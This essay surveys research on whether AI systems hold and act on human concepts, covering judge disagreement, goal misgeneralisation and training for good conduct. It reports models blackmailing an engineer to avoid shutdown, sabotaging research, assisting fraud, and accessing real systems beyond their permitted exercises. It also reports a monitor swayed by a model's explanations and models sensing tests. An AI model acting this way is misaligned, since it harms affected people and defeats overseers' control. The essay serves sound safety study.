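He and colleagues then asked five open models whether answers from real conversations obeyed 56 rules adapted from the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and on two of these it happened in over 85 per cent. One of the two requires an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and it is unclear how advice about a spreadsheet, for example, could do that.

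Stronger models disagree too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time judge 5,000 answers against OpenAI's specification. Any two judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of the answers. One answer gave a parent a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 approved it because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. Both judges applied the same rules to the same answer, but their concepts of factual accuracy covered different cases. Claude 4 Sonnet was not always the stricter judge. On a question about bank loans, o3 flagged a missing disclaimer and Claude 4 Sonnet found no violation.

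These figures probably overstate disagreement in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed their questions to set one value against another. Some of the disagreement also arises because individual models are inconsistent. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two answers a written principle favoured. Different models agreed 73 per cent of the time, but on a comparable measure a single model agreed with itself only 81 per cent of the time. Differences between models therefore account for about 8 of the 27 points of disagreement, and most of the rest would exist even with a single model.

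The choice of judge can still change a result considerably. In *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), three models scored the same stored answers against the same rules. All three ranked the tested systems in the same order, but one system's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 between judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. A company could reasonably rely on the ranking, but not on a claim that a system meets a certain percentage of its obligations.

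Models can also state the same rule but apply it differently. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), four models all said they would refuse any request for dangerous advice about poisoning animals. When the researchers tested them with reworded requests and further harmful variants, their scores for consistency with that rule ranged from 0.21 to 0.72.

### What reduces the spread, and at what price

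He and colleagues borrowed two remedies from the law. One was to tell the judges how to read a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They tried 12 such instructions on the five rules the models had disagreed on most. Judges given no instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on every rule. How much an instruction helped depended on the rule.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. Here a single model played 12 interpreters, one for each instruction, and the researchers measured disagreement by entropy. The entropy is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. Small changes in wording reduced it sharply on 5,000 new conversations:

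| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "Respect" people's privacy, reputation and property | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |

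Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the first rewritten rule clearly requires less. A recipe for soup doesn't promote torture, so it obeys the new rule. It doesn't oppose torture either, so under the original rule an interpreter would have to decide whether it complied. The new wording removes the disagreement partly by no longer requiring opposition to torture. He et al. caution that consistent judgements needn't match what the rule's author intended.

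Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, shows more directly that judges can come to agree on wrong answers. He asked four models whether conditions in rules could be settled by a fixed procedure, such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months", or needed judgement, such as "the disclosure is adequate". The models often disagreed about conditions from the European Union's AI Act and American financial guidance. When Rhodes gave them more detailed instructions with worked examples, they became unanimous on 71 conditions that had divided them. These new unanimous answers were right 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 88.8 per cent where the models had agreed without the added instructions.

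The 71 conditions were harder than the rest, and the majority had been right on only 49.3 per cent of them before the extra detail was added, so the detail did help a little. But when Rhodes used eight different worked examples, all equally correct, the models became unanimous on a partly different set of conditions and were right 75.9 per cent of the time. The choice of examples had changed the models' concept in a way the written definition did not explain. These accuracy figures are approximate, because another AI model supplied most of the labels that Rhodes treated as correct.

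People who write rules can at least find out where readers will differ. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule's ambiguity by asking a range of people, or models simulating them, how it applies to particular cases. One such case might be whether a student may use AI to quiz herself on the course if her school forbids using it for homework. The researchers included some rules that sounded decisive but divided readers over cases. Their measure identified these rules, but models that simply rated each text for ambiguity did not. Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement between models can also help locate problems. When five OpenAI models gave very different answers to a question, all five broke the specification in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent when their answers were similar. Many of these failures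 came from contradictions or vague wording in the specification.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A system can also acquire the wrong goal without misreading any words. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers never intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts the standard example of an agent that is rewarded only for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin is nearly always at the end of the level, so the agent learns to go to the end. The designers specified the right goal, but the training levels didn't distinguish it from the wrong one, just as the emeralds seen before midnight didn't distinguish "green" from "grue".

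Later work has made such failures more predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze. Some agents learned one goal and others learned two in succession. They then gave each agent choices between two objects, using 276 pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so an agent trained on a red cross would tend to prefer a blue cross to a red ring. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new.

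The agents had also formed fairly coherent preferences about objects they had never seen, although nothing in training required it. Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent, and in about 90 per cent of new pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. These were small networks that saw only mazes, so whether large language models follow similar patterns remains open.

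One remedy is to train on cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates this by favouring training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that runs to the end of the level does badly when the coin is elsewhere, so it trains on more such levels. This reduced misgeneralisation, but it requires a reward that is also correct in the new situations. Such a reward is harder to provide for fair advice than for collecting a coin, because designers cannot easily check whether advice is fair.

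Language models can generalise even more surprisingly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes experiments by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code also made it give malevolent answers to unrelated questions. Later work found that some apparent fixes only hid the behaviour until a particular kind of prompt brought it back.

### Checking a decision without understanding it

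People could catch many of these failures if they could judge each decision as the system made it, but that is difficult when the decision rests on concepts they lack. For AlphaGo's move 37, the result of the game provided a test. When there is no such test, people have to follow the system's reasoning or trust it.

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof, which is a better test than waiting for the result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was no accompanying paper, only source code in Lean, a language that allows this kind of check. The code runs to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities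 certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results of checks on all 175,187 parts of the code, including some by independently written programs. Four days after the certification, *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers.

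Mathematicians needed to share a concept of what the hypothesis claims, but they didn't need to share any of the concepts the proof might use. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal version of the hypothesis, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

No such checker exists for "harm". To build one, people would first have to write a formal statement of what counts as harm and agree that it matched their concept in every case that might come up. Models already disagree about much shorter rules, and people's judgements of safety vary widely. A checker also couldn't correct a bad statement. For example, if someone defined a safe street as one with no reported crime, a computer could prove that the lane of broken flagstones was safe.

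People can check some parts of a decision. Rhodes describes a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is *material* takes judgement. Leaving that judgement to another AI model brings back the original problem, because the second model may share the first one's blind spots. Rhodes tried accepting automatic checks when they agreed with a model acting as judge. Checks that had agreed with the judge in the past continued to do so, but they were no more likely to concern conditions that a fixed procedure could settle. Such a check reproduces the judge's mistakes, like the reporter that tells people what they would believe about the diamond.

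Some rules are harder to check than they look. One rule for an AI agent that handles credit forbids it to mark a customer's consent as logged unless the customer has explicitly consented. The agent writes that entry itself, so looking it up would show only that the agent's account of its own conduct was consistent, not that the customer had consented.

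## Does an AI that has a human concept also act on it?

Current language models can explain what theft, consent and privacy are, and they usually recognise examples. One could therefore object that mismatched concepts aren't worth worrying about. If AI systems already understand people's concepts well, the danger comes from the systems' goals, because a system could correctly identify what counts as harm and cause it anyway.

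*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that supports the objection, because a better concept of blackmail would not have helped. In a fictional test, an older Claude model read emails revealing that the man due to shut it down was having an affair. Models that chose to threaten him often reasoned that this "could be considered blackmail" but did it anyway, because a shutdown would stop them from pursuing their assigned goal.

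### Four abilities

People say that a system "has" a concept when it can do any of several different things. Suppose the woman of eighty gets a new assistant that stores data on paving and lighting. It might be able to:

* *define* a safe street, by mentioning level paving and a light at the crossing
* *apply* the concept, by sorting streets into safe and unsafe ones
* *predict* how she would apply it, by forecasting that she would call the empty lane unsafe, whatever its own verdict
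* be *guided* by it, by choosing her route accordingly.

An assistant with the first three abilities could still send her down the lane if the part that chooses routes cared only about distance.

Whether a system acts on a concept may depend on how it represents the concept as well as on its motives, which are all the objection considers. If a model uses one internal pattern to answer questions about consent and another to plan its actions, training could improve the answers without changing the plans. Even if the system has a suitable goal, that goal must refer to some internal version of "consent", which may differ from the one it uses to answer questions.

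An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows that context can stop a model from using what it knows. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm, it got only 48.1 per cent right, about what guessing would give. They traced the errors to internal signals for harm and refusal, which together stopped the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal signal brought accuracy back to 93 per cent, so the model still had the information.

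A model's good conduct can also depend on context. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. If so, training had tied the model's good conduct partly to a character called Claude.

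### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured the gap between defining a concept and using it. They start by observing that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give that definition and write haikus to match. A few well-chosen questions, which they call a *keystone*, are therefore enough to test a person's understanding.

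Let f\* be the correct way of applying a concept and f the way a model applies it. The model has *Potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if

f(x) = f\*(x) for every question x in the keystone, but f ≠ f\*

No person who passed the keystone would have such an f, so an exam that works for people can fail for a model.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models' definitions were right 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then looked at how the models used the concepts they had defined correctly:

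| Task | Reported failure rate | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55, where 1 is guessing | Wrong a little over a quarter of the time |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | Wrong 40 per cent of the time |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | Wrong 40 per cent of the time |

GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't.

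That sort of contradiction differs from having a stable but unusual concept. To tell the two apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, then had the same model classify it in a separate query. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves about 30 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so about 2 per cent of the time, although it failed 39 per cent of the writing tasks. Some of its mistakes may therefore reflect a consistent concept that differs from ours, whereas GPT-4o seems to have had no single version of the concept.

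The researchers did not give the same tasks to people. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but students sometimes recite definitions they can't use. To allow for this, the researchers also required models to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. Later performance was only modestly better under this stricter requirement.

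These results describe models that are several generations old. *Humanity's First Exam* found that current models are more reliable on simple questions, but it did not compare how well they define a concept with how well they use it. The 2026 study is closer to that comparison. Its four models stated a rule about dangerous advice and then applied it inconsistently, which suggests that newer models can still state rules about their own conduct without reliably following them.

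### Predicting a verdict and acting on it

A model can predict people's judgments without sharing them. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge depends on this difference, because a reporter that predicts what people would believe can look like one that reports what it knows. Kutasov and colleagues saw a milder version in models they had trained on documents about Claude's values, which answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product.

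A model may also do something it has judged to be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further cases in which leading models, acting as autonomous agents in experiments, sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Models can generally explain why fraud is wrong, so better definitions are unlikely to prevent such cases.

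### Does training in good conduct carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues tried to make models act on what they know. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 records in which an AI faced a temptation and resisted it. They then ran three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, although the training cases closely resembled the tests.

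Next they produced training answers in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The AI resisted the temptation in both sets of training answers, so the added reasoning seems to have caused the drop.

The most efficient training material consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. The AI itself faced no temptation. Training on these conversations reduced the rate of misconduct to about 1 per cent, as much as training on a set 28 times as large in which the AI faced the dilemmas. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Without that rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent.

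Training on cases like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits, where training on the advice did better. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not written to address blackmail. The benefits of such documents persisted through further training.

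Giving a model reasons may help because examples of good conduct fit many rules, just as the green emeralds fitted "grue". A model that sees an AI refuse to blackmail someone could learn to avoid threats, to avoid private emails or to respect people's decisions. An explanation shows which of these matters. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given the same training in good conduct can adopt different values if they are first trained on documents describing different values. This supports the reply to the objection, because what a model learns from an example depends partly on the concepts it already has.

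Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues. They showed that some kinds of training carry over, but mostly in experiments on two small or mid-sized models with a few kinds of test, and their weakest method generalised poorly.

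*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures. Every Anthropic production model since Claude Opus 4.5 has used the techniques that Kutasov and colleagues describe, and some of those models later behaved badly in situations that Anthropic had not anticipated in its tests.

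### Models that left their exercise

The clearest of these cases come from cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Each model was given a practice task and told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth, which involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model.

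There are three possible explanations. A model may have lacked a concept, such as the concept of a system outside the exercise. It may have had the concept but held a false belief about its surroundings. Or it may have disregarded a limit it knew about.

A missing concept is the least likely explanation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from Mythos 5's incident, out of context, to separate copies of the model, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had treated only 1 per cent as a sign that the internet was real. For the research model, the figures were 66 and 31 per cent while it was investigating whether the internet was real.

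The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies had to answer a question that the acting model could ignore. This explains little of the gap, since Mythos 5 ignored the question for 27 per cent of its actions but called the evidence simulated for 72 per cent. A more serious problem is that the acting model had read a prompt saying there was no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation, and the copies had not. The figures show that the models could tell real systems from simulated ones, but not how much of their error was unreasonable.

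Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, since the models had apparently thought their targets were part of the exercise. Such a false belief still explains the research model's behaviour fairly well. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion, as it also did in 75 per cent of replays. When researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it always stopped. When it was given a way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so every time, soon after its original target had disappeared.

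A false belief could explain Opus 4.7's behaviour only if the belief was about permission. When asked during the attack, the model said 89 per cent of the time that its target was a real company, but 75 per cent of the time that it had authorisation. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that it did not cover them. Opus 4.7 therefore had a usable concept of authorisation but hadn't checked whether it applied. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's systems from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining engagement was reading.

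Mythos 5 provides the best evidence of a model disregarding a limit. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its most harmful plan, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that they might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent, yet it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the stronger signs. It never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. A plain statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it then looked for a simulated alternative.

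Mythos 5 thus respected the limit when it had no room for doubt, but not when it only had good reason to think that real people might suffer. Anthropic now describes the problem as both recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In all three incidents, the published evidence fits this account better than it fits a missing concept. The evidence that a model disregarded a limit is clearest for Mythos 5, while it remains plausible that the research model made an honest but biased mistake.

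Even so, how a concept connects to action may matter. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the decision. The model presumably understood the reminder equally well in both cases, but the reminder's influence faded as the model continued its task.

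### Comparing judgement with action

Researchers could distinguish these explanations more reliably by having a model judge the same case it acts in. They would give two copies of the model the record of a task up to a decision. One copy would carry on with the task, while the other would read the record as an observer of someone else's work and judge whether the next step was acceptable. Both would need the same information, including any false statement about internet access. The researchers would then repeat the comparison with the true facts stated plainly.

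| Observer | Acting copy | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing wrong, even with the facts stated | Takes the step | A missing concept, or one with different boundaries |
| Thinks the systems are simulated, but objects once it has the facts | Takes the step, but stops once it has the facts | A false belief |
| Recognises the limit | Recognises it too, and takes the step | A known limit disregarded |
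| Recognises the limit | Argues that it doesn't apply, and takes the step | Reasoning biased by the task |
| Recognises the limit | Stops | A concept that guides action, at least in this case |

Anthropic has already done something similar with newer models. It gave Claude Opus 5 the research model's record up to the point just before that model began attacking its neighbours on the network. Opus 5 almost always carried on. When asked immediately afterwards whether the reasoning in the record was biased, it almost always said yes. A leading question may have prompted that answer, and most of the record was another model's work, but the result shows that a model's sound judgement after the fact may reveal little about what it will do next.

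The observer should not see the acting copy's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's explanations, and about 50 per cent when it could not. The monitor had accepted the argument in those explanations that everything was simulated, so its verdict was hardly independent.

Awareness of being tested weakens the evidence in every row of the table, some rows more than others. An observer that suspects a test may give the answer it thinks the tester wants. A correct verdict would then show only that it can predict how people apply the concept. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13 per cent otherwise, so its answers depended partly on the supposed audience. Test awareness less easily explains a failure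 to see anything wrong, because a model trying to impress a tester would have no reason to fail.

Harmful actions also become ambiguous when a model believes its surroundings are fake. In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1. In all of these harmful runs, the model had correctly concluded that its surroundings were fake in some way. Such a run may show that the model is willing to do harm, or only that it is willing to act this way where nobody can get hurt.

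Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misconduct in Anthropic's tests, but the model had also become much better at noticing when it was in a test. The acting copy in the last row of the table may therefore have stopped because of the limit or because it suspected that someone was watching.

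Researchers can look for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Inspecting internal states may help, but in the Mythos 5 investigation this gave only weak evidence that the model privately doubted its own story. Researchers could also apply the comparison to records of ordinary use, where the model had a real task and less reason to suspect a test.
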